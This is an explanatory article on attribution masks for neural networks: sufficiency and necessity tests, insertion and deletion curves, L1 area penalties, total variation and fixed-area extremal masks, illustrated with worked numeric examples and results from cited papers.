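# Area penalties and whole-curve objectives for finding small attribution masks

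## What is an attribution mask, and what makes one faithful?

An attribution mask is a list of numbers, one for each part of an input or of a neural network, that marks which parts a model's output depends on. Researchers compute masks because nobody can tell why a network produced an output by reading its weights. An image classifier, for example, uses millions of multiplications to turn a grid of pixels into a probability for each label. A mask for one label on one picture marks the pixels that label's probability depends on.

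Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, computed a mask for the label "chocolate sauce" and found that it marked a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. When they obscured each object by hand, hiding the spoon lowered the label's score more than hiding the jar did. This was probably because the training pictures with that label seemed to contain more spoons than jars. Masks also work inside language models, where they cover neurons or attention heads (the units that carry information from one word to another) instead of pixels.

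### Masks and replacement values

An input x has d parts. A mask m ∈ [0,1]^d gives each part a value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the part and 0 removes it. The mask's area is the sum or average of these values and measures how much of the input the mask keeps.

Removing a part is less simple than it sounds. A classifier needs some number at every pixel, so something has to stand in for whatever the mask takes out. That stand-in is the replacement value, r, and the masked input is

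m·x + (1−m)·r

with the multiplication done part by part. If a pixel has brightness 200, its replacement has brightness 100 and its mask value is 0.5, the masked pixel has brightness 150.

Suppose a frozen classifier, one whose weights stay fixed, gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 on a photograph of a dog on a lawn. (The numbers in this example are invented.) We divide the photograph into four pieces of equal area, so d = 4. The pieces hold the face, the trunk, the legs and a patch of empty lawn. The mask (1, 0, 0, 0) keeps the face and replaces the other three pieces with the matching parts of r, a heavily blurred copy of the photograph. If the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.60 on this masked input, the drop from 0.90 comes entirely from the blurring, because the classifier has not changed. Real masks are much finer. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, which many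 methods group into a few dozen regions.

Fong and Vedaldi tried a constant colour, random noise and blur as replacements. A survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, lists others, including the average input and a sample from the training data. The choice affects the attribution even when the model and prediction stay the same. The survey gives the example of a model that multiplies two features, f = x₁·x₂, with its output explained at (1, 1). Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. It gives each feature half the credit when the reference is (0, 0), but gives the second feature all the credit when the reference is (1, 0), because the first feature then never changes.

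To mask a part inside a network, researchers usually replace its value with the one it takes on a different input. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) run a language model on two prompts and blend each component's ordinary value with its value from the second prompt. The mask sets the proportions, as in the formula above, but for components instead of pixels.

### Sufficiency and necessity

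An explanation is commonly defined as faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's behaviour on a particular input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that this definition is incomplete because it leaves open what the explanation is taken to mean. A mask that marks a dog's face might mean that the face is enough for the model to give the label, or that the model would not give the label without it, and these two claims need different tests.

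Sufficiency is the first. Keep the marked part, replace the rest, and see how much of the output survives. Necessity is the second. Replace the marked part, keep the rest, and see how much of the output disappears. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, write them, for a set of regions S and a classifier f that returns the probability of the label, as

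sufficiency(S) = f(only S kept)

necessity(S) = 1 − f(S removed)

The dog's face has a sufficiency of 0.60. If covering the face with flat grey lowers the probability of "dog" to 0.40, its necessity is also 0.60. Work on text often uses versions from DeYoung and colleagues, which instead subtract the new probability from the original one, here 0.90. The face's sufficiency is then 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, where lower is better. Its necessity, which they call "comprehensiveness", is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, where higher is better.

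The sufficiency and necessity tests can disagree. In a photograph of two dogs, either dog may be sufficient for the label and neither necessary. Shanklin and colleagues built a case with four features in which the two tests rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. With scores rescaled so that the full input gets 1, keeping only features 2 and 3 gives 0.35 and keeping only features 3 and 4 gives 0.30, so the first pair scores better on sufficiency. But removing features 2 and 3 leaves 0.25, while removing 3 and 4 leaves 0.05, so the second pair scores better on necessity. The reversal comes from the tests rather than from erratic behavior in the model, since adding a feature never lowers the model's score.

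Necessity and sufficiency are easy to confuse. Fong and Vedaldi report that the face of a Pekinese was a "minimally sufficient" part of its photograph, but their search looked for a small region whose blurring suppressed the label, which is evidence of necessity in the terms used here. Passing the sufficiency test also doesn't make a mask a full account of the decision. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) states that its masks contain enough for the prediction but may not contain everything that contributed to it.

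So calling a mask "faithful" means little without specifying the test, including the replacement value. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only relative to a stated family of interventions and a stated tolerance. It also requires that training covered the altered inputs used in the test. An ordinary classifier would not meet this requirement if the test used photographs with three of their four quarters blurred and its training included none like them.

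### Sets and rankings

A mask whose values are all 0 or 1 describes a set of parts, because each part is either in or out. A ranking orders all the parts from most to least important, without fixing how many to include.

Thresholding turns a ranking into sets. Sort the parts by their scores, choose a budget k, give the top k parts the value 1 and the others 0. For the dog, with the order face, trunk, legs, lawn, the budgets 1 to 4 give

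- k = 1: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- k = 2: (1, 1, 0, 0)
- k = 3: (1, 1, 1, 0)
- k = 4: (1, 1, 1, 1)

Raising the budget adds a part and never removes one, so the masks are nested, each inside the next. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn to Rank* that only the order of the scores affects the masks. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 produce the same four masks as scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

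Nested masks can't always be the best at every size, because regions can be useful only in combination. If region A is the best single region but B and C together are the best pair, no ranking can put A first and still have B and C as its top two. Gu and colleagues divide images into 64 regions, which allows more than four billion choices of 8 regions, and a ranking offers only one of them. A ranking is more useful when the right size isn't known in advance, because it supplies a mask of every size, but someone who needs a single mask of a fixed size loses nothing by searching for it directly.

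### Insertion and deletion curves

A ranking can be tested at every budget and the results plotted as a curve, whereas a set can be tested only once for sufficiency and once for necessity. The standard pair of curves comes from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which scores pixels by running a classifier on thousands of randomly masked copies of an image. Samek and colleagues had published a score based on perturbing an image in order of claimed importance in 2017.

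The insertion curve takes four steps:

1. Start from a heavily blurred copy of the image and record the probability of the label.
2. Restore the pixels that the ranking puts first, a fixed number at a time.
3. Run the classifier again and record the new probability.
4. Repeat until the original image is back, then plot probability against the share of pixels restored.

The deletion curve instead starts from the original image and sets the highest-ranked pixels to a constant value, batch by batch, until none of the photograph is left. A good ranking makes the insertion curve rise early and the deletion curve fall early. At a given budget, the height of the insertion curve is the sufficiency of the top-k set, and one minus the height of the deletion curve is that set's necessity.

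Petsiuk and colleagues used different replacement values for insertion and deletion. Pasting pixels onto a plain canvas creates sharp outlines, and a classifier might mistake an oval patch for a balloon. Blur softens the outlines, so they used it for insertion. Blur worked badly for deletion because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contained from its surroundings.

Here are both curves for the dog, with five points each.

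| Share of the image inserted or deleted | "Dog" under insertion | "Dog" under deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 25% (face) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 50% (face, trunk) | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 75% (face, trunk, legs) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The usual summary of a curve is the area under it, or AUC. The trapezoidal rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas of the strips below them. Each strip's area is its width times the average of its two heights. For insertion, the four averages are 0.325, 0.725, 0.900 and 0.925, which add up to 2.875. Multiplying by the strip width of 0.25 gives an AUC of about 0.72. The same calculation for deletion gives about 0.27.

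If we reverse the ranking, so that the lawn comes first and the face last, the insertion probabilities might become 0.05, 0.05, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.90. The area would then fall to about 0.29. Both insertion curves start at 0.05 and end at 0.90 because every ranking starts from the same blurred image and finishes with the same photograph, so the curves can differ only at the points in between.

Some papers don't use trapezoids. Schinagl and colleagues, for example, define the area as the plain average of the probabilities over all budgets from 1 up to the number of pixels. On the dog's four steps this gives 0.825 instead of 0.72, a large gap that shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. Their definition also makes it easier to see that an insertion AUC is the average output over a series of nested masks, one of each size.

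A higher insertion AUC and a lower deletion AUC are better, so subtracting deletion from insertion gives a single number to maximise. For the dog it is 0.72 − 0.27, or about 0.45. *Group-CAM* (2021) reported this difference as an "over-all score", and *Poly-CAM* (2022) justified it by arguing that a good map should do well on both curves. On ImageNet photographs and a ResNet50 classifier, Petsiuk and colleagues measured 0.727 for insertion and 0.108 for deletion with their own method, a difference of 0.62. Grad-CAM, a widely used method based on gradients, scored 0.677 and 0.123, a difference of 0.55. Such figures are comparable only when the classifier, the images and the replacement values match, and the curves themselves have faults as measures.

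Real classifiers also produce dips like the one at the end of the dog's insertion curve, from 0.95 to 0.90. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) reports a subset of a washbasin photograph that a classifier labelled with a confidence of 0.757, although the whole photograph got only 0.6. A sufficient mask can even stop being sufficient when it is made slightly larger. In one case, a small set of pixels was enough for the label "ladybug", but adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to a newt. The complete photograph was labelled "ladybug" again.

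The plot has the same form for components of a language model. Arora and colleagues put the share of components kept on the horizontal axis and the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one on the vertical axis. They rescale this preference to be 0 when every component takes its replacement value and 1 when none does. Plots of preserved output against the share of parts kept, including the insertion curve, are called faithfulness curves.

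### Faithful is not the same as compact

The definition of sufficiency doesn't limit a mask's size. A mask with every value set to 1 leaves the input x, and therefore the output, unchanged, whatever the replacement value. It passes the sufficiency test perfectly without showing which parts mattered. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, makes this point and therefore scores size separately. It rescales the mask values to add up to 1 and takes their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. For a mask with four values, entropy ranges from 0, when one part has all the weight, to log 4 (about 1.39), when the values are equal.

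A mask is compact if it is small for the output it preserves, and how small it can get depends on what it must preserve. Averaged over three classifiers and three sets of images, Kelly and Chockler's method needed about 4% of the pixels to keep the original label. It needed about 53% when removing the pixels also had to change the label and keeping them had to reproduce the original confidence. Neither figure is the true size of the explanation, because each depends on the requirements set for the mask.

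For the dog, a mask of the face alone keeps a probability of 0.60 with a quarter of the area, and a mask of the face and trunk keeps 0.85 with half. Sufficiency favours the larger mask but compactness may favour the smaller, so an automatic search needs a rule for balancing the two. The usual rule adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the mask's area. The newer one optimises over all sizes instead. Schinagl and colleagues train a ranking directly on smoothed versions of the insertion and deletion areas. Arora and colleagues draw a random mask size at each training step, so that over many steps a single ranking has to preserve the output at every size.

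## Why is the area of a mask penalised?

To find a mask automatically, a program adjusts it step by step to lower a number called the loss. If the loss is just the gap between the classifier's original output and its output on the masked input, the mask that keeps everything minimises it, because the gap is zero. *Start Smart* (Uendes, Yu and Hoogendoorn, 2025) calls this all-ones mask trivial for that reason. A loss that rewards a high probability instead of a matching one helps only a little. On the dog photograph, the resulting mask removes only the lawn, which raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.95.

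Without an area penalty, a search for a necessary region has the opposite problem. Its aim is to lower the probability, so the best mask removes the whole photograph. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, warn that a network trained to produce masks may learn to keep everything or remove everything, depending on which of the two aims it has. Penalising area rules out both answers. A small mask is also easier to read. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, notes that many researchers measure the size of an explanation because it should not overwhelm its user.

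### The penalised objective

Fong and Vedaldi wrote down the standard objective in 2017. Let f(m) be the probability of the label on the masked input. Their preservation form looks for the mask that minimises

λ · Σ mᵢ − f(m)

and their deletion form looks for the mask that minimises

λ · Σ (1 − mᵢ) + f(m)

The penalty, weighted by the sparsity coefficient λ, applies to each part kept in preservation and each part removed in deletion. The L1 norm of a list is the sum of its absolute values, and since mask values are never negative, the L1 norm of a mask is its area.

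For the dog, the preservation loss at four prices is:

| Pieces kept | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Face | −0.55 | −0.40 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Face, trunk | −0.75 | −0.45 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| Face, trunk, legs | −0.80 | −0.35 | −0.05 | 0.85 |
| All four | −0.70 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 1.50 |

Across the columns, the mask with the lowest loss has three pieces, then two, then one, then none. The classifier and the photograph are the same throughout, so the size of this mask depends on λ, and the researcher cannot tell from the loss which λ to use.

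Fong and Vedaldi ran their experiments with the deletion form. They optimised a mask of 28 by 28 values for 300 steps, enlarged it to the size of the photograph, and set λ to 0.0001. The area penalty turned out not to be enough. Some masks altered the image in small, highly structured ways that upset the classifier without covering the object. One added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another put sharp marks in the sky instead of deleting the pole it was supposed to find. So they added a second penalty, total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring mask values, and they averaged the output over small random shifts of the mask. The full deletion loss is

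λ₁ · Σ (1 − mᵢ) + λ₂ · Σ |∇mᵢ|^β + average of f over the shifts

where ∇mᵢ is the change in the mask from position i to its neighbours. They used λ₂ = 0.01 and β = 3.

To test whether the masks were small, Fong and Vedaldi drew the tightest box around each one, blurred the box, and recorded how far the label's probability fell. On average, their boxes were smaller than those of every other method they compared, at four levels of suppression from 80% to 99%. This is evidence that the masks are compact under a necessity test that uses blur as the replacement value. However, the method often produced no useful mask for very small objects, which they blamed on the L1 and total-variation terms.

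The method also applies beyond images. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2023) optimises masks over both text and images, regularising for sufficiency, necessity and compactness together. Other researchers have learned masks over the components of language models.

### Why a sum and not a count

The most direct way to ask for a small mask is to limit the number of parts it keeps. This count of non-zero values is called L0. Solving the problem exactly is extremely hard. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) call a set of features relevant if the classifier's expected score stays nearly constant when all the other features take random values. They proved that finding small relevant sets is complete for NP^PP, a class of problems thought to be much harder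 than NP. Even approximating the smallest set to within any non-trivial factor is NP-hard.

Practical methods therefore solve an easier problem. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) starts from binary masks with at most ℓ ones, then lets the values range from 0 to 1 and replaces the limit on the count with λ times the L1 norm, which is the sum of the mask values. For a binary mask, this sum equals the number of nonzero values. Lowering a value from 0.7 to 0.6 reduces the sum by 0.1 but doesn't change the number of nonzero values. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the sum, which has a slope of 1 at every point, but not the count, whose slope is zero almost everywhere.

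A sum of squares would also have a usable gradient, but the slope of mᵢ² is 2mᵢ, which fades as mᵢ approaches 0. Squared penalties therefore tend to leave many small values in the mask, whereas the L1 penalty pushes each value down with the same strength until it reaches 0.

The easier problem is not necessarily convex, so it may have several solutions, and gradient descent can reach different ones from different starting masks. Uendes and colleagues observed that methods for images usually start with every mask value at 1, and methods for time series with every value at 0.5. They proposed starting instead from the size of the classifier's gradient at each feature, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With this change, existing methods reached their target scores faster and in some cases ended with better scores. A published mask may therefore depend on its starting values as well as on the model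 and λ.

### Which parts survive the penalty

The effect of the L1 term on a single part follows from one derivative. Write the preservation loss as

J(m) = λ · Σ mᵢ − f(m)

and let gᵢ = ∂f/∂mᵢ be the marginal effect of part i, the rate at which the label's probability rises as the mask lets more of that part through. Then

∂J/∂mᵢ = λ − gᵢ

If gᵢ is larger than λ, raising mᵢ lowers the loss, and the search keeps raising it until it reaches 1 and can go no further. If gᵢ is smaller than λ, the search lowers mᵢ until it reaches 0. So at a minimum,

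- gᵢ > λ means mᵢ = 1
- gᵢ < λ means mᵢ = 0
- 0 < mᵢ < 1 is possible only if gᵢ = λ

Mask values between 0 and 1 occur when a part has diminishing returns. Suppose a part with mask value m adds 0.4m − 0.2m² to the probability, so its marginal effect is 0.4 − 0.4m. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the marginal effect equals the penalty weight at m = 0.75, and the search stops there. With λ = 0.5, the marginal effect is below the penalty weight at every m, so the mask value goes to 0. If the marginal effect were a constant 0.4, the mask value would go to 1 with λ = 0.1 and to 0 with λ = 0.5.

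The replacement value enters this calculation as well. Applying the chain rule to the masked input gives

gᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) · (slope of f at the masked value of part i)

for a single brightness value, with a sum over the three channels for a colour pixel. A pixel that already equals its replacement has xᵢ − rᵢ = 0 and no marginal effect. Any positive λ removes it, however much the classifier relies on it. With black as the replacement value, a dog's black nose drops out of the mask, although the classifier still sees a nose there.

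The marginal effect also depends on the rest of the mask. In the photograph of two dogs, once the mask keeps one dog, the other adds almost nothing, so the penalty removes it. The remaining mask is compact and sufficient, but a reader can't tell from it that there was a second dog. The reverse happens when two parts help only in combination. Adding either one alone to an empty mask has no effect, so neither is added, but removing either one from a full mask does damage, so both stay.

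Phang and colleagues plotted the mask values from several trained mask networks and found that most pixels lay close to 0 or 1. This fits the derivation but doesn't isolate the effect of the L1 term, because their networks pass each value through a function that flattens out near 0 and 1, and their loss has other terms.

### The penalty as a prior

The L1 term can also be read as an assumption about masks, made before anyone runs the model. Suppose each mask value is an independent draw from the density

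p(mᵢ) = λ · e^(−λmᵢ) / (1 − e^(−λ)), for mᵢ between 0 and 1

This is an exponential density cut off at 1. It is highest at 0 and falls steadily. Multiplying the densities of all the parts and taking the negative logarithm gives

−log p(m) = λ · Σ mᵢ + constant

which is the area penalty. The constant is the same for every mask, so it has no influence on which one wins. If the rest of the loss is −log f(m), then minimising the whole is the same as maximising f(m) · p(m), the usual Bayesian recipe of evidence times prior. With Fong and Vedaldi's −f(m) the match is only formal, because a plain probability sits where the recipe has a log-likelihood.

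A small λ can still be a strong assumption about a whole picture. At λ = 0.0001, the density for one pixel is only 0.01% higher at 0 than at 1. Over 50,176 independent pixels these ratios multiply, so the density of the empty mask is about 150 times that of the full one.

The name "sparsity prior" is slightly misleading, because draws from this density are not sparse. At λ = 1 their average value is 0.42, and the probability of an exact zero is 0. A finished mask contains zeros because the search picks the maximum of f(m) · p(m), which often lies at the edge of the permitted range. Since the draws are independent, the density is the same for a solid patch as for the same values scattered across the picture.

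Uendes and colleagues relate the penalty to information theory. They describe mask methods as trading the damage done to the prediction against the complexity of what remains, with a sparse mask as the simplest way to reduce complexity. This makes L1 one of several possible complexity penalties, but the choice of λ is still arbitrary. A researcher who applies one λ to two classifiers, one that recognises dogs by the face and one that needs the whole scene, assumes that the same trade-off between area and prediction suits both. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that papers should state them alongside the heatmap. For an L1 mask, these would include λ, the replacement value, and whether the area is a sum or an average.

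### Networks that predict masks

Optimising a fresh mask for each photograph takes hundreds of runs of the classifier. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, instead trained a second network to produce the mask in one pass, at more than a hundred images a second. Its loss has four terms:

λ₁ · TV(m) + λ₂ · average(m) − log f(m) + λ₃ · f(1 − m)^λ₄

TV is total variation, and f(1 − m) is the label's probability when the mask is inverted and only the unmarked part remains. The third term therefore trains for sufficiency and the fourth for necessity. They used a blurred copy as the replacement half the time and a random colour with noise the other half, to stop the network from adapting to one kind of replacement.

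Here λ₂ is 0.001. Because the area is an average over pixels, keeping the entire photograph adds at most 0.001 to the loss, about as much as a fall in the label's probability from 0.900 to 0.899. Taken at face value, this is a very weak preference for small masks. Coefficients from different papers can't be compared directly, because a λ of 0.001 on a sum over 50,176 pixels would penalise the same mask 50,176 times as much.

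The area term had another use in their training. When they always supplied the correct label, the network learned to ignore it and mark the main object. To prevent this, they supplied a false label 30% of the time and applied only the area term to those examples. An empty mask minimises the loss on those examples, so the network has to detect whether the named object is present.

Dabkowski and Gal evaluated their masks mainly by localisation, which counts an error when the box around a mask overlaps too little with a human-drawn box around the object. With the GoogLeNet classifier, their masks had an error of 36.9%, against 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks and 46.3% for a fixed central rectangle. They also proposed a score closer to a sufficiency test. To compute it, they crop the image to the box, run the classifier on the enlarged crop, and take log(a) − log(p), where a is the crop's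 share of the image area (counted as at least 5%) and p is the label's probability. Lower scores are better. Their masks scored 0.318, the central rectangle 0.645 and the human-drawn boxes 0.284. Above the 5% floor, halving the crop's area offsets halving the probability. Dabkowski and Gal didn't report results without the area term, so we can't tell from their figures how much it contributed.

Three years later, Phang and colleagues changed one design choice at a time. They made the L1 penalty conditional, following earlier work by Zolna and colleagues. For a mask meant to preserve the label, the penalty applies only if the classifier labels the kept part correctly, and for a mask meant to destroy the label, it applies only if the classifier gets the remainder wrong. A mask that fails incurs no area penalty, so the network can't lower its loss by shrinking a mask that already fails. It can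 with an ordinary L1 penalty, as in the dog table, where the empty mask has the lowest loss at λ = 0.6.

They trained mask networks for a fixed classifier, each with one of three aims: a correct label for the kept part, a low probability for that label on the remainder, or maximum uncertainty on the remainder. Localisation error varied only from 39.7% to 41.2%, but the average mask value ranged from 11% to 58%. They had tuned the penalty weight λ separately for each aim to minimise localisation error, so the mask sizes reflect λ as well as the aim.

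Aiming for both a correct label on the kept part and uncertainty on the remainder cut the error to 35.7%, and giving each aim its own L1 coefficient helped a great deal. Forcing the masks to be strictly 0 or 1 did not improve results much, which suggests that relaxing the count to a sum does little harm by this measure.

The error fell further, to 33.4%, when they kept retraining the classifier on masked images alongside the mask network. But they point out that such masks mark what any classifier might use and may be inadequate for explaining a particular one. Their best localisation scores therefore came from masks that were less suited to attribution. These results from 2017 and 2020 are dated and used classifiers from the mid-2010s. They are better evidence about finding objects than about faithfulness under a sufficiency or necessity test.

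### Comparing area terms directly

Unlike the comparisons so far, *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of removing the area term. It does this for VisionMask, a network that explains the actions of game-playing agents. VisionMask produces a mask over the screen for each possible action, and its training loss favours masks that lead the agent to choose that action when it sees only the marked part. A second term favours masks that leave the agent as uncertain as possible when it sees only the rest.

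*What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder et al., 2022) trains masks for image classifiers with a loss that sets both a minimum and a maximum area, to keep the masks small but not empty. For VisionMask, Zuo and colleagues replaced this loss with an L1 term because they thought a mask for an action the agent didn't choose should be allowed to be empty.

They compared the variants on *Super Mario Bros*. "Same action" is the share of screens on which the agent keeps its original action when it sees only the masked screen. Sparseness is the Gini index of the mask values, which is high when a few pixels hold most of the weight. All figures are percentages, and higher is better for every measure except deletion.

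| Training loss | Same action | Insertion | Deletion | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action terms only | 96.7 | 56.7 | 23.7 | 24.0 |
| With uncertainty on the rest | 96.5 | 56.5 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| With uncertainty and L1 area | 95.9 | 67.6 | 20.4 | 62.3 |
| With uncertainty, L1 and total variation | 95.6 | 64.6 | 20.7 | 60.5 |
| Minimum-and-maximum area loss instead of L1 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 21.1 | 73.8 |

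Adding the L1 term raised the insertion score by 11 points and lowered deletion by more than 3, but it also lowered "same action" by 0.6 points. Insertion and deletion depend entirely on the order of the pixels' values, and they probably improved because without an area penalty most pixels get high values, so their order carries little information. Choosing L1 over the minimum-and-maximum loss made a smaller difference, 3.3 points of insertion and 0.7 of deletion. This difference could be noise, because the comparison covers only one game and doesn't report the spread across repeated training runs.

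The sparseness scores are harder to trust. The L1 version scores 62.3 and the minimum-and-maximum version 73.8, but the paper's main results list a sparseness of 82.3 for VisionMask on the same game, with the same action, insertion and deletion scores as the L1 version. If 82.3 is right, L1 produced the sparser masks.

The formula that Zuo and colleagues print is the absolute difference between the mask's average value and a target, a_max, so it isn't a plain L1 penalty either. With a target of 0.1, an empty mask and a mask covering 20% of the screen both incur a penalty of 0.1, so the loss discourages the empty masks that the change was meant to allow. This is closer to fixing the area than to penalising large masks. When they raised the target from 0.1 to 0.4, sparseness fell from 79.0 to 48.1, but the insertion score stayed at 57.0. In that experiment, the mask's size changed a great deal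 but the quality of its ranking, as measured by the insertion test, did not. The insertion scores were about 10 points below the 67.6 in the table, so some other setting must have differed too.

### Area ignores arrangement

An L1 penalty is the same for four neighbouring pixels as for four scattered ones, but total variation is higher for the scattered pixels. Dabkowski and Gal, and later Phang and colleagues, defined total variation as the sum of squared differences between each mask value and its neighbours to the right and below. Away from the border, a solid block of two by two pixels has 8 edges where a 1 meets a 0, so its total variation is 8, while four isolated pixels have 16 such edges and a total variation of 16.

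Squaring the differences makes the penalty favour soft edges, because a sharp step from 0 to 1 adds 1 to it, while two steps of 0.5 add only 0.25 each. Dabkowski and Gal complained that masks optimised for one image need a heavy total-variation penalty to suppress artefacts and come out blurry. The need for the term seems to vary. Fong and Vedaldi relied on it, VisionMask scored slightly worse with it, and the best setting in the search for one of Phang and colleagues' networks omitted it.

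Total variation is also purely local. Once four pixels are isolated, moving them further apart leaves it unchanged. Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, proposed a measure that takes the distances into account. It keeps the 20% of pixels with the strongest attributions and joins them by a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight lines that connects them all. Then it computes

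(number of pixels ÷ length of the tree) × (1 ÷ √area of the outline around them)

and multiplies by a constant for the image size. The first factor is high when the pixels cluster, and the second when the whole group covers little ground. Leaving out the constant, four pixels give:

| Arrangement | L1 area | Total variation | Spanning-tree measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block of two by two | 4 | 8 | 1.33 |
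| Corners of a square, 4 pixels apart | 4 | 16 | 0.083 |
| Corners of a square, 40 pixels apart | 4 | 16 | 0.0008 |

On real attributions, structural compactness mostly agrees with sparseness, but Mesgari and colleagues show a pair of maps in which the one with higher sparseness (0.88 against 0.83) has lower structural compactness (122 against 148). The measure always keeps 20% of the pixels, so it depends only on their arrangement and can't replace an area penalty. Mesgari and colleagues use it to score finished maps, not to train them.

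It is still unclear whether structural compactness captures what people find readable, because they ran no user study. The score also favours blobby maps. When they smoothed one method's maps by increasing amounts, the score peaked well past the point that looked best to them. Across 250 images, they found no consistent correlation between structural compactness and ROAD, a faithfulness test that removes pixels and measures the effect on the classifier.

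## What changes when the size is fixed instead of penalised?

Masks made with λ = 0.0001 and λ = 0.001 are hard to compare because λ has no unit that a reader would understand. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) made this criticism in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, two years after two of them had proposed the penalised objective. That objective adds the classifier's score, the mask's area and its smoothness, which have no common scale, so the meaning of the trade-off is unclear. Area is easy to understand, since anyone can picture a tenth of a photograph, so they fixed it in advance and searched only for the highest score.

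Fixing the area can also produce masks that no λ will produce. Suppose a label's probability is 0.05 with no pieces, 0.15 with the best mask of one piece and 0.85 with the best mask of two, because the two pieces help mainly in combination. The preservation losses are then −0.05, λ − 0.15 and 2λ − 0.85, respectively. One piece beats none only if λ is below 0.10, and beats two only if λ is above 0.70, so a penalised search never returns one piece. As λ rises past 0.40, the best mask changes from two pieces to none. A search with the size fixed at one piece can still return the best one-piece mask.

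Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same argument about training neural networks. A weighted sum reaches only the points on the convex envelope of the trade-off curve, and the weight sets the rate at which one term trades against the other, not the level of either. In their example, searching for a coefficient that would leave half of a network's weights at zero took seven training runs, while a method that takes the limit as given can do it in one. They restrict their case to non-negotiable requirements and accept penalties for softer preferences. Mask size is usually a preference, so the stronger reason for fixing it is that readers can then compare masks.

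### Building an extremal mask

For an area a, given as a share of the image, Fong and colleagues look for

m_a = the smooth mask of area a that gives the highest score f(m)

Here f(m) is the classifier's score for the label before conversion to a probability. The replacement is a blurred version of the image, and the mask controls the strength of the blur, so a pixel with a mask value of 0.5 gets half the maximum blur width.

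Because gradient descent can't work with a count of pixels, Fong and colleagues sort the mask's values from smallest to largest and compare them with a template that has the right number of zeros followed by the right number of ones. The squared distance between the two becomes a penalty:

R_a(m) = Σ (sorted mᵢ − templateᵢ)²

For the four pieces of the dog photograph and an area of one half, the template is (0, 0, 1, 1). The mask (0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2) sums to 2, so its L1 area is already correct. Its sorted values are (0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9), and their squared distance from the template is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.30. The penalty pushes the two largest values up to 1 and the two smallest down to 0. A penalty on the difference between the sum and its target would be zero here, so it would not change this grey mask.

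The template penalty also needs a coefficient, but it only has to be large. Fong and colleagues start it at 300 and double it twice during the search. They expect it to have little effect on which mask the search selects once the mask's area nearly matches the fixed size.

Smoothness gets a similar treatment. Instead of penalising rough masks, the search considers only smooth ones, which it builds from a coarser grid of values. Ordinary smoothing averages each value with its neighbours, so an isolated 1 shrinks and the mask turns grey. Fong and colleagues take a maximum instead:

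m(u) = the largest value of k(u − v) · m̄(v) over all positions v

where m̄ is the coarse mask and k is a bump that equals 1 at its centre and falls off with distance. A 1 in the coarse mask stays a 1, with a slope around it, and the finished mask never changes faster than the bump does. In practice they use a softened maximum, because a true maximum passes a gradient to only one position at a time.

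The last step is to repeat the search at several areas and pick one. Fong and colleagues set a threshold, f₀, and define

a* = the smallest a for which f(m_a) ≥ f₀

The mask at a* is the extremal mask. It is appealing because finding it also shows that no smaller mask in the permitted family reaches the threshold. This holds only if every search finds the best mask for its area and the sweep covers every area. The main experiments use gradient descent, which can't guarantee finding the best mask, and test only six areas (5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%).

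### What the sweep shows and what it costs

Plotting the score of m_a against a shows how much of the output is preserved at each mask size. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping the best 15% or so gave a higher score than keeping everything, and blurring the best 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything. On 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area grew towards a*. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because it leaves out areas above a* and because an image whose a* is 5% or 10% passes automatically. With the usual six areas, such an image has no two smaller masks to compare.

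A sweep finds a separate mask for each size, and these masks need not be nested. Its curve therefore shows how much output a mask of each size can preserve, but it isn't the insertion curve of a single importance ranking. If every search finds the best smooth mask for its size, no ranking made of smooth masks can score higher at any size tested.

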